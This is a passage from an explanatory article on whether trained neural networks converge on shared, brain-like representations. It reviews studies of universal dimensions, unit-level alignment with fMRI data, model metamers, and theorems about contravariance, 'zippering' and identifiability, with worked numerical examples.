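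In an invented example, a dimension's activity for four new photographs is 2, 0, −1 and −1, and a second network predicts 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. Both sets average zero, so their correlation is the sum of the products, 5, divided by the square root of 6 × 4.5, which gives 0.96. If three further networks score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.40, the median of the four is 0.88. The mean would be lower, at 0.78, because of the network that scored 0.40. If predictions from the eight people's brains score 0.45, 0.38, 0.52, 0.41, 0.36, 0.48, 0.43 and 0.33, the dimension's brain similarity is their mean, 0.42.

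Chen and Bonner calculated both scores within three sets of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their random seed, 19 with different designs and nine trained on different tasks. In all three sets, most dimensions scored near zero on both, but a small group scored high on both, and these appeared at every depth. Almost no dimension resembled the brain without recurring in other networks. Dimensions that did so should have been common if a particular design or task were responsible for the similarity to brains.

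When the researchers reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, its geometry matched the brain's about as well as before, or slightly better. In the last layers, the universal dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as food, sports or animals. Untrained networks with random weights also shared dimensions, but these mainly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness and resembled the brain much less.

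The count of idiosyncratic dimensions exaggerates how different the networks are, because a dimension that carries almost none of a layer's activity counts as much as the one that carries the most. Dimensions with more variation tended to be more universal, but universality also differed widely among dimensions that ranked close together in variation. The main networks had all learned from related collections of photographs, so the shared dimensions might come from those collections. A preliminary comparison of four networks trained on quite different images, including one set of faces, still found shared dimensions that resembled the brain.

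*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method to extract dimensions from 162 models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in monkeys' object-recognition cortex. Neither model size nor performance explained which dimensions became universal.

In language models, too, a small part of the activity seems to account for the match with the brain. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Finn (2026) found that a set of directions in the model's activity, numbering only 1% to 3% of its dimensions, predicted the brain activity of people listening to speech as well as the full model did. These were not the directions in which the model's activity varied most. They also worked for new participants and, less well, for other datasets.

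Two networks can share a dimension without sharing a module, because each principal component can combine every unit in a layer, and rotating the layer leaves activity along the components unchanged. The small networks A and C have identical principal components, but only A has separate units for colour and shape.

### A comparison of 630 models

If networks become more like brains as they improve, better models should match brain scans better. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 630 models, using scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The 594 vision models received the photographs, and the 36 language models received written captions in short prompts. The researchers used a version of CKA to compare activity about three-quarters of the way through each model with activity in 180 brain regions. A model's brain similarity was its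 average score for the nine regions it matched best.

Language models that were more similar to the brain tended to score higher on a combined set of reasoning and knowledge tests, with a correlation of 0.89. For vision models, the correlation between brain similarity and accuracy at naming objects was 0.53. Brain similarity therefore accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in performance among the language models but less than 30% among the vision models. The similarity scores were low, at under 0.1 for vision models and about 0.2 for the best language models.

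Larger language models usually do better on tests, and Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can rise with a model's width even when there is no real correspondence. These models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Shen and colleagues describe the trend for vision models as consistent across sizes, but their results include no correlation that holds size constant, and neither does the abstract of the 2026 conference version, also titled *Alignment between Brains and AI*. Until someone corrects the analysis for size, the 0.89 is an upper estimate of the link between ability and similarity to the brain. The 36 models also come from only a few families, so they provide fewer than 36 independent observations.

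Shen and colleagues also followed two families of models through training. In the language models, brain similarity levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half of their final values. In the vision models, brain similarity reached 85% of its maximum after 20% of the training images, and accuracy rose more slowly. In the preprint, they suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary "stepping stone" towards higher ability. For the later conference abstract, they also tested whether past values of one quantity help to predict the other, and found that similarity predicts later performance better than performance predicts later similarity. There they describe brain-like representations more cautiously, as an "early-emerging correlate of learning".

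The cautious wording is better supported. Both quantities could depend on something else that changes early, such as how well the network has learned the common patterns in its data. Kapoor and colleagues found that networks also come to resemble each other early in training, long before their performance peaks. Test scores may also lag because a model gets no credit on many questions until its answer is exactly right, even if it has been getting closer for some time. To show that brain-like activity is necessary, researchers would have to prevent it from forming and see whether the model still learned the task.

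Other evidence suggests that better performance doesn't always bring a closer match to the brain. Feather and colleagues point out that brain-matching scores have levelled off or fallen in several lines of work while models kept improving. According to the conference abstract for the 630-model study, the language models' results reflect "visual-semantic alignment", because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures. They were not reading the captions, so the high correlation is weak evidence that these models process language as people do.

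### Single units and the order of layers

Rotating a network's representation doesn't change its CKA or linear prediction score, so neither measure can show whether individual units correspond to anything in the brain. Khosla and Williams contrast the arbitrary basis hypothesis, that systems share a geometry but spread it across their units differently, with the convergent basis hypothesis, that the units themselves come to respond alike.

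Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this by rotating activity in small steps. If $X$ is the table of a network's activity and $Q$ a random rotation, they replace $X$ with

$$X_\alpha = XQ^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the units are the original ones, and at $\alpha = 1$ each is a random mixture of them. The distances between stimuli are the same for every value of $\alpha$. The researchers then match units one at a time with voxels, or with units in another system. The match should stay constant under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, but should get worse as $\alpha$ rises if the original units matter.

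Khosla and colleagues found that the original axes matched better than rotated ones between people, between vision or hearing networks of different designs, and between such networks and the corresponding brain systems. The networks had none of the biological needs that might lead a brain to set tissue aside for faces or food. The researchers also found that the original axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than rotated ones, which suggests why brains and networks might both favour them.

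This is the best evidence so far that brains and networks share more than geometry, because the test can distinguish network A from network C. But when the brain data come from fMRI, the test matches an artificial unit to a whole voxel, which can respond most strongly to faces even if few of its neurons respond only to faces.

The effect is much weaker for language. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 language models and to brain scans of people reading 627 sentences in two experiments. They matched each reliable voxel in the language network with its single best unit and checked the match on new passages. The average correlation was 0.065 with the original units and 0.054 after a full rotation in one experiment, and 0.071 and 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell in all 12 models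 in both experiments, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. But a correlation of 0.065 means a single unit predicts less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in a typical voxel.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best possible match. The original units fell well short of it, whereas in the vision networks and sensory cortex that Khosla and colleagues studied, they came much closer. They call the units of language models "partially canonical". In Pythia models trained from different seeds, the advantage of the original units over rotated ones was close to zero before training and grew most after about 60 billion tokens. The overall alignment that Kapoor and colleagues measured between Pythia models peaked much earlier, so the small unit-level advantage seems to keep growing after the broader similarity has settled.

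The layers of vision networks also correspond to stages of the visual system. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared 37 vision and language models with the Natural Scenes scans. Early visual cortex matched the first layers of vision models best, while an area at the side of the brain that responds to people and animals matched the last layers. An area for the layout of scenes matched a broad range of layers, so layers and regions don't correspond one to one. Across the cortex, vision models better matched the regions whose geometry was more alike in different people.

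Language models showed no such order. They mainly matched the brain area for people and animals, starting from the first layer. This is partly because the models received a caption, which already names what is in the picture, whereas the brain had to work that out from light. Even for vision models, the order of layers is only modest evidence of shared modules, because any system that builds complex features out of simple ones must compute the simple ones first, whatever parts it uses.

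### Matching activity without matching modules

Some of the similarity between networks and brains exists before training. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared trained and untrained image networks with the human object-recognition area. The trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation than the untrained ones, so the untrained networks accounted for nearly two-thirds as much as the trained ones. An untrained network still preserves differences between pictures in brightness, contrast and layout, and the brain responds to those differences too. Researchers therefore have to subtract an untrained baseline before attributing any similarity to learning.

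In the same study, reweighting each network's features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124%, more than training did. The networks contained useful features, but not in the proportions found in the brain. A flexible fit can therefore hide a real difference between systems, just as linear prediction gives A and C a perfect score.

More demanding experiments can reveal such differences. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys equally well. Researchers used each model to create images intended to push the neurons' firing to chosen levels. Showing the monkeys these images revealed differences between the models. A model can predict responses to ordinary photographs by relying on features that usually occur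 together, but a designed image can separate those features.

One network can also predict activity in several brain regions that do different jobs. Neuroscientists divide higher visual cortex into three pathways. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) found clearly different response components in each pathway, including components for faces, places, bodies, text and food in one of them. Yet networks trained on a single task predict all three pathways surprisingly well. If the same units can predict all three, then predicting one pathway doesn't show that the network has a separate part for that pathway's job.

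The most direct test starts with brain regions that people are known to share. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used a standard test for locating brain regions to search 35 vision networks for units that responded most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or words. All the trained networks had such units, and the untrained ones did not. They then compared these units with nine human brain regions, using 515 photographs.

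| Comparison across photographs | Between people | Between networks and people |
|---|---|---|
| Average response of the region | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Pattern of responses within the region | 0.47 | 0.21 |

No network matched human brains as closely as they matched each other. The differences were also systematic. The human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the place area responds less to a scene when people are in it, but the networks' units showed neither pattern.

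Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed the category-selective units and tried to predict the brain regions again. They found these units neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. Activity outside the network's face units therefore also predicts the face area, so a high prediction score for that area can't be used to identify a face module.

The networks may still have modules, since Dobs and colleagues' damage experiment revealed a face module in one. Networks and brains can both have parts specialized for faces and still respond differently to individual pictures. To compare the modules themselves, researchers would have to match a set of units with a brain region, then check whether disabling the units impairs the same abilities as an injury to the region does.

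Another approach is to build the brain's divisions into a model. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave seven experts to models that handle video, sound and text. Each expert corresponded to one of seven large brain networks and was first trained on brain data. This raised accuracy by 6.42 percentage points on average. In a related test, matching the experts to the correct brain networks worked better than shuffling them, at least on questions similar to those in training. The brain's division of work may therefore help a model, but the experiment can't show that models develop it on their own, because the researchers supplied it.

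### Inputs that people and networks treat differently

Most prediction scores come from ordinary photographs or sentences, for which many different features give similar predictions. Researchers learn more from inputs chosen so that those features give different predictions. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture rather than the overall shape of objects. If so, a network could predict the responses of a visual area well without recognising objects the way people do.

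Word order provides a similar test for language. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a brain-imaging study suggesting that language models organise the meanings of such sentences quite differently from people. A comparison using only sentences about different topics could miss this difference, because the words alone would distinguish the sentences.

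Researchers can also search directly for inputs that a network treats as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a real picture or a recording of a spoken word. The network then gave the new input the same label as the original. But people usually couldn't recognise the inputs matched at a late layer, and many still looked or sounded like noise.

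Every recognition system must ignore some differences, such as where in a picture a dog is standing. These networks had learned to ignore differences that people rely on. Comparisons on natural photographs rarely reveal this, because almost no photograph looks like noise to a person but produces the same network activity as a picture of a dog. If an altered picture evokes the same activity in a late layer as the original, the brain responses predicted from that layer must also be the same, even if a person sees a dog in one picture and static in the other.

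Other networks also often failed to recognise these artificial inputs, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to it. Feather and colleagues add that the more a model ignores the same things as other models, the more likely it is to ignore the same things as people. Similarly, Chen and Bonner found that dimensions peculiar to one network were the least likely to appear in human visual cortex.

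## Mathematical arguments that hard tasks force similar solutions

Comparisons of trained networks show how similar they are, but not whether the task forced them to be similar. Some researchers argue that a hard enough task has few good solutions. If so, two networks that do the task well would be alike even if they started training with different weights, and a brain that does the same task might resemble both.

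### The contravariance principle

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) call one task harder than another if every network that can do the first can also do the second. The solutions to the harder task are then a subset of the solutions to the easier one, so among networks of a given size, the harder task can't have more solutions. They call this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions goes down as difficulty goes up. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins infer that any two networks that can sort the photographs probably share the features that matter for the task. Similarly, fins evolved separately in several lineages and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming.

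They describe the principle as a tautology, and it is one if it claims only that harder tasks have fewer solutions. But the remaining solutions need not be more alike. Suppose that ten networks solve an easy task, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. Of the 45 pairs, nine (20%) are mismatched. If a harder task rules out eight of the nine similar networks, the only pair left is mismatched. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) makes the same objection, that a few very different solutions are more varied than many nearly identical ones. The definition also leaves most real tasks unranked by difficulty. For example, it ranks neither recognising photographs nor translating text as harder, because a network that does one can't do the other.

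Cao and Yamins accept that a brain structure may owe its form to evolutionary history rather than the demands of a task, and they don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They recommend comparing brains with networks on demanding, natural tasks, using networks only just large enough to do them.

### Kinks and matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. Let $z_\ell(x)$ be the list of totals that reach the units of layer $\ell$ for input $x$, before the nonlinear function, and let $z'_\ell(x)$ be the same list in a second network. The two layers are weakly aligned if

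$$z'_\ell(x) = T z_\ell(x) + a$$

for every input in the task, where the table $T$ and the constants $a$ lose no information. Such an affine map can rotate, stretch and shift the activity. The layers are strongly aligned if every unit has its own partner in the other network and the two totals differ only by a constant factor. Weak alignment thus resembles a perfect score for linear prediction, and strong alignment a perfect one-to-one match.

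The small networks A and C are weakly but not strongly aligned. To see how a ReLU affects this, suppose that A's two units receive totals $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that C's units receive the same totals rotated by 45 degrees, $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt{2}$. If $z_2$ stays at 2 while $z_1$ rises from −1 to 1, the units have the following activities after the ReLU.

| $z_1$ | A, first unit | A, second unit | C, first unit | C, second unit |
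|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.71 |

A's first unit stays at 0 until $z_1$ reaches 0 and then starts to rise, so its graph has a kink. If the next layer gives this unit any weight, the kink appears there too. C's units and all weighted sums of them change at a constant rate over the whole range. An affine map that loses no information can tilt or shift a bent line but can't straighten it. The next layers of A and C therefore can't be weakly aligned, whatever weights C has.

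C's units also have kinks, but in different places, where $z_1+z_2=0$ and where $z_1=z_2$. For the next layers to agree everywhere, each unit in one network must switch on or off exactly where some unit in the other does. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places differ only by a constant factor, so the units match up to scale, which is the core of the proof. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, Yamins and Nayebi use the curvature of each unit's response instead of a kink.

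A unit produces a visible kink only if the task's inputs take its total across zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi call such a unit a used axis. They measure a task's difficulty by $m$, the smallest number of used axes in a layer with which any network of the same general design can reach a given level of error. If two networks are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and no two units in a layer share a kink, every used unit in the earlier layer has a partner. For a layer of $d$ units in a network that reaches that level of error,

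$$\text{share of units matched} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

If the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs 100, the theorem guarantees that at least 10% of the units match. If the network uses more than the minimum, such as 600 units, all 600 must match.

The task's difficulty matters less in this theorem than the principle suggests. The theorem shows that one kind of similarity between networks implies a stricter kind, and difficulty only sets a minimum for the number of units involved. If one network used a unit that had no counterpart in the other, their next layers would not be weakly aligned, so the theorem would not apply to them.

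Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let $\omega_\ell$ and $\omega_{\ell+1}$ be the typical errors of the best affine maps at the two layers, and $\lVert W'\rVert$ the size of the weights between those layers in the second network. The share of units that match to a chosen accuracy is at least

$$\frac{m}{d} - \frac{\left(\lVert W'\rVert\,\omega_\ell + \omega_{\ell+1}\right)^2}{\kappa^2 d}$$

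where $\kappa$ depends on the accuracy and on the set of networks under comparison. In an invented case with $m = 100$, $d = 1{,}000$, $\lVert W'\rVert = 3$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and errors of 1 and 2, the second term is 0.1 and cancels the whole guarantee. Halving both errors restores 7.5%. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated $\kappa$ for any real design, so nobody yet knows how small the errors must be.

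### Alignment that spreads back from the last layer

Another theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. Each total there is a weighted sum of the nonlinear outputs of the previous layer. If only one set of units could produce that sum, both networks must have those units, so the previous layer is strongly aligned. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, back towards the input, a process Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering".

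Zippering requires each layer to be minimal, with no idle units, no duplicates and no pairs whose kinks cancel. Even then there are exceptions. Using ChatGPT-5.5-Pro for several hours, the researchers found two small softplus networks with the same output but different units in the middle. Networks of that design have 15 adjustable numbers, but this family of exceptions has only 12 free ones because certain weights must be exactly 0 or −1, so a network with randomly chosen weights would have no chance of belonging to it.

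Yamins and Nayebi prove that such exceptions always occupy a negligible part of the space of possible weights. But training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could still favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but leave the question open. The question deserves attention for networks trained to be sparse, because sparse training sets many weights to exactly zero.

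Some of the pattern appears in practice. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Thobani and colleagues (2025) on copies of an AlexNet-like image network that differed only in their random seeds. At each layer, the copies were close to weakly aligned before the nonlinear function and much less so after it. The next layer's weights then brought them back into closer alignment.

In the approximate version, errors can grow at each step back. Let $e$ be the mismatch at the last layer and $L$ the largest factor by which a mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before, here taken to be the same for every layer. The share of units that match with accuracy $\theta$ at a layer $n$ steps back is then at least

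$$1 - \frac{e^2 L^{2n}}{(1-\theta)^2 d}$$

With invented values of $e = 0.1$, $L = 2$, $\theta = 0.9$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the guarantee disappears within five layers.

| Layers back from the last | Share of units guaranteed to match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 74.4% |
| 5 | none |

Many current networks have dozens of layers. The theorem guarantees nothing about their early layers unless $L$ is close to 1 or the last layers agree almost perfectly, although the early layers may still match.

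### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

Zippering starts from last layers that are already aligned, so it matters whether training aligns them. Identifiability theory studies the related question of how closely two models' representations must agree if the models have the same outputs.

Many classifiers and language models turn an input $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, and have another such list, $g(y)$, for each possible answer $y$. The probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))$. Comparing it with a fixed reference answer $y_0$ gives

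$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)^{\top}\bigl(g(y)-g(y_0)\bigr)$$

Now choose $M$ answers whose differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ point in independent directions, and make these differences the columns of a table $G$. If a second model, with $f'$ and $G'$, gives exactly the same probabilities, then $G^{\top}f(x) = G'^{\top}f'(x)$, and so

$$f(x) = (G^{\top})^{-1}G'^{\top}f'(x)$$

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves, for a broad family of models, that the two representations differ only by a linear map. The main condition is that the lists $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ vary in all $M$ directions. GPT-2 easily meets the condition on the answers, $g(y)$, because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. But the linear map may be a rotation, so the result on its own doesn't identify individual units. It also covers only the last representation before the output.

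Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar internal representations. For example, two models could arrange the same classes around a circle in different orders. If both give almost all the probability to the right class, their outputs are nearly the same and differ only in the tiny probabilities of the wrong classes. For a picture of a truck, one model's second choice may be a ship and the other's a horse.

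Nielsen and colleagues built such a pair of models and made both increasingly confident. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of the representations never rose above 0.001, on a score that ignores linear maps and has a maximum of 1.

They also found that two networks trained on small photographs arranged the classes in different orders. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their similarity score was only 0.55. This example shows that equally good models can differ inside. It doesn't show that models with nearly equal outputs can, because the divergence between these two models' outputs was about 1.1. The researchers had also restricted the last representation to two dimensions, which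 forces ten classes into something like a ring, and a wider layer would give the classes more room.

If two models' outputs are close by a measure that gives weight to unlikely answers, their representations can differ only by a limited amount. Nielsen and colleagues prove this for a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves it for one based on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. However, ordinary training mainly rewards a high probability for the right answer and does little to control how a model divides the remaining probability among the other answers. Two models can therefore both have a very low training loss without the close agreement in the last layer that approximate zippering requires.

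### Spare capacity in real networks

Engineers usually give networks more units than a task needs. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this weakens their case less than one might expect, because $m$ should be compared with the layer width $d$, not the total number of weights. They note that larger language models keep getting better at predicting text when they also get more data and computation, so the added units are probably useful. They suggest that $m/d$ may be moderate or high in real networks, but they don't estimate it for any. Researchers could estimate it by narrowing one layer, retraining, and finding the width at which performance drops.

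Language models offer a partial test. In a transformer, the theorems predict matching attention heads and matching units inside the feed-forward layers, but they do not predict matching units in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1% to 4% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons had close counterparts in other training runs. Attention heads in middle layers are also unstable. The mismatch may arise because GPT-2 uses a nonlinear function called GELU, for which Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results but have not proved zippering. More likely, these models are far from minimal, or their layers are not aligned closely enough for the guarantee to apply.

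Spare capacity may even make networks more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points on a plane. The wider networks had more similar representations. The representations compared had two dimensions at every width, so the inflation of scores that Gröger and colleagues found in wide layers doesn't explain the trend. The contravariance principle by itself would not predict it either, since a wider network has more ways to do the same task.

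### Matched units and matched modules

If every unit in every layer is used and has a partner of the same sign in the other network, the weights between units in one network also correspond to the weights between their partners in the other. Damage to matching sets of units would then have matching effects, and any modules in one network would also be in the other. The theorems don't imply that either network has modules, because two networks could share every unit and still use all of them for every ability.

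The conclusion is weaker with partial matching, because a unit can be essential without being used in the theorems' sense. In the original network A, for example, the totals are always 0 or 1, so they never cross zero and the ReLU changes nothing. Neither unit therefore counts as used, yet removing the second one destroys the network's ability to judge colour. The first theorem also allows the constant factor between partners to be negative, so one unit might respond to circles and its partner to everything except circles. Silencing them would then affect different inputs.

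The theorems compare units, so they don't predict or explain the coarser similarity that Han and colleagues found in how different models divide tasks among their neurons.

### One rhythm from many circuits

The best-known evidence that very different circuits can do the same job comes from a small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach. These neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse.

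About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the natural range, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) passed.

These two tests fit Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty, because every circuit that passed the strict test also passed the loose one. The strict test reduced the number of solutions by a factor of nine, as the principle requires, but barely reduced their variety. All 150 combinations of model neurons still appeared, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths, from absent to very strong. The seventh was almost always weak or absent, as it is in real animals. Even among 633 circuits whose rhythms were within 10% of the same target on every feature, most synapses varied over the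 whole range.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can adequately show how real circuits are built. But measurements in animals support part of the conclusion. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important properties of the real circuit vary two- to sixfold between individuals. When researchers changed the temperature or acidity, all the crabs they tested coped well with large changes, but extreme changes exposed hidden differences by making the rhythm fail in ways that varied from crab to crab. Prinz and colleagues had noted that requiring a circuit to work under varied chemical conditions might narrow the range of solutions.

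The simulations varied the strength of connections but kept the same basic layout. The circuits were all selected to have the same three kinds of neuron firing in the same order. Similarly, in the fly's wiring, strong connections recur but their exact strength varies. The simulations are evidence against the idea that a circuit's weights can be predicted from its behaviour, but much weaker evidence against the claim that solutions share parts.

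Multiple realisability is the philosophical idea that one function can have many physical forms. Hilary Putnam and others used it to argue that if quite different physical systems can have the same mental state, that state can't be identical with one kind of brain state. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) relates this idea to trained networks. Its networks had identical settings and learned the same outputs, but their activity differed qualitatively and fell into a handful of classes.

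The number of forms a solution can take depends on how finely one describes them. Two corkscrews with different handles may count as one solution, because both grip the cork with a spiral, or as two. A pump that pushes the cork out with air has no spiral, so it is a different solution on almost any description. Cao and Yamins expect solutions to be alike in "functionally relevant ways", but if that means whatever all the solutions share, no evidence could count against their claim. Yamins and Nayebi avoid this problem by specifying in advance that units must match except for a scaling factor.

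### Costs that select a solution

If a task has many solutions, something other than the task must determine which one a system adopts. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied this with a very simple task, in which a linear recurrent network receives one number and must output it after a delay. To succeed, the network's weights have to satisfy only one equation, and a network of 100 units has 10,200 weights.

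The best solution depends on what training penalizes. If it penalizes large weights, the network holds the number in one steady pattern of activity. If it penalizes activity, the network passes the number along a chain of many patterns, stays almost silent during the delay and amplifies the signal just before the answer is due. This makes the network sensitive to noise. In such a network, the patterns with the most activity are not the ones that most affect the answer, so a similarity score dominated by strong activity could miss the patterns that do.

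Yamins and Nayebi suggest that brains may use as few parts as possible because evolution favours saving energy. Qian and Pehlevan's model shows that saving energy need not have this effect. In the model, reducing activity spreads one number over more patterns, and the minimum activity required falls as the network grows. The model is linear, so the theorems about kinks don't apply to it.

Some demands on a network constrain its internal representations much more than others. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images, laid out as a picture, looked like two elephants. The network still classified every training image as before. They prove that in two-layer linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor resistance to input noise rules out such arbitrary representations.

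Training itself can also make networks alike on easy tasks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how a preference for simple solutions can lead separately trained networks to essentially the same solution, even when the task allows others. It cites a large set of networks trained on one decision task that covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings. However, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for one task and one training objective, though the part that produced the slowest rhythm stayed largely independent across runs.

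Agreement between trained networks is not enough to show that a task was hard. A better test is to vary the difficulty while keeping the training procedure fixed. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when recurrent networks were trained from different random seeds, harder tasks made their activity over time more similar but their weights less similar. Yamins and Nayebi regard this as support for their theory, because networks with different weights can compute the same thing if their units are reordered, rescaled or duplicated. If they are right, harder tasks make networks more alike in what they compute, but comparing weights is a poor way to measure that similarity.
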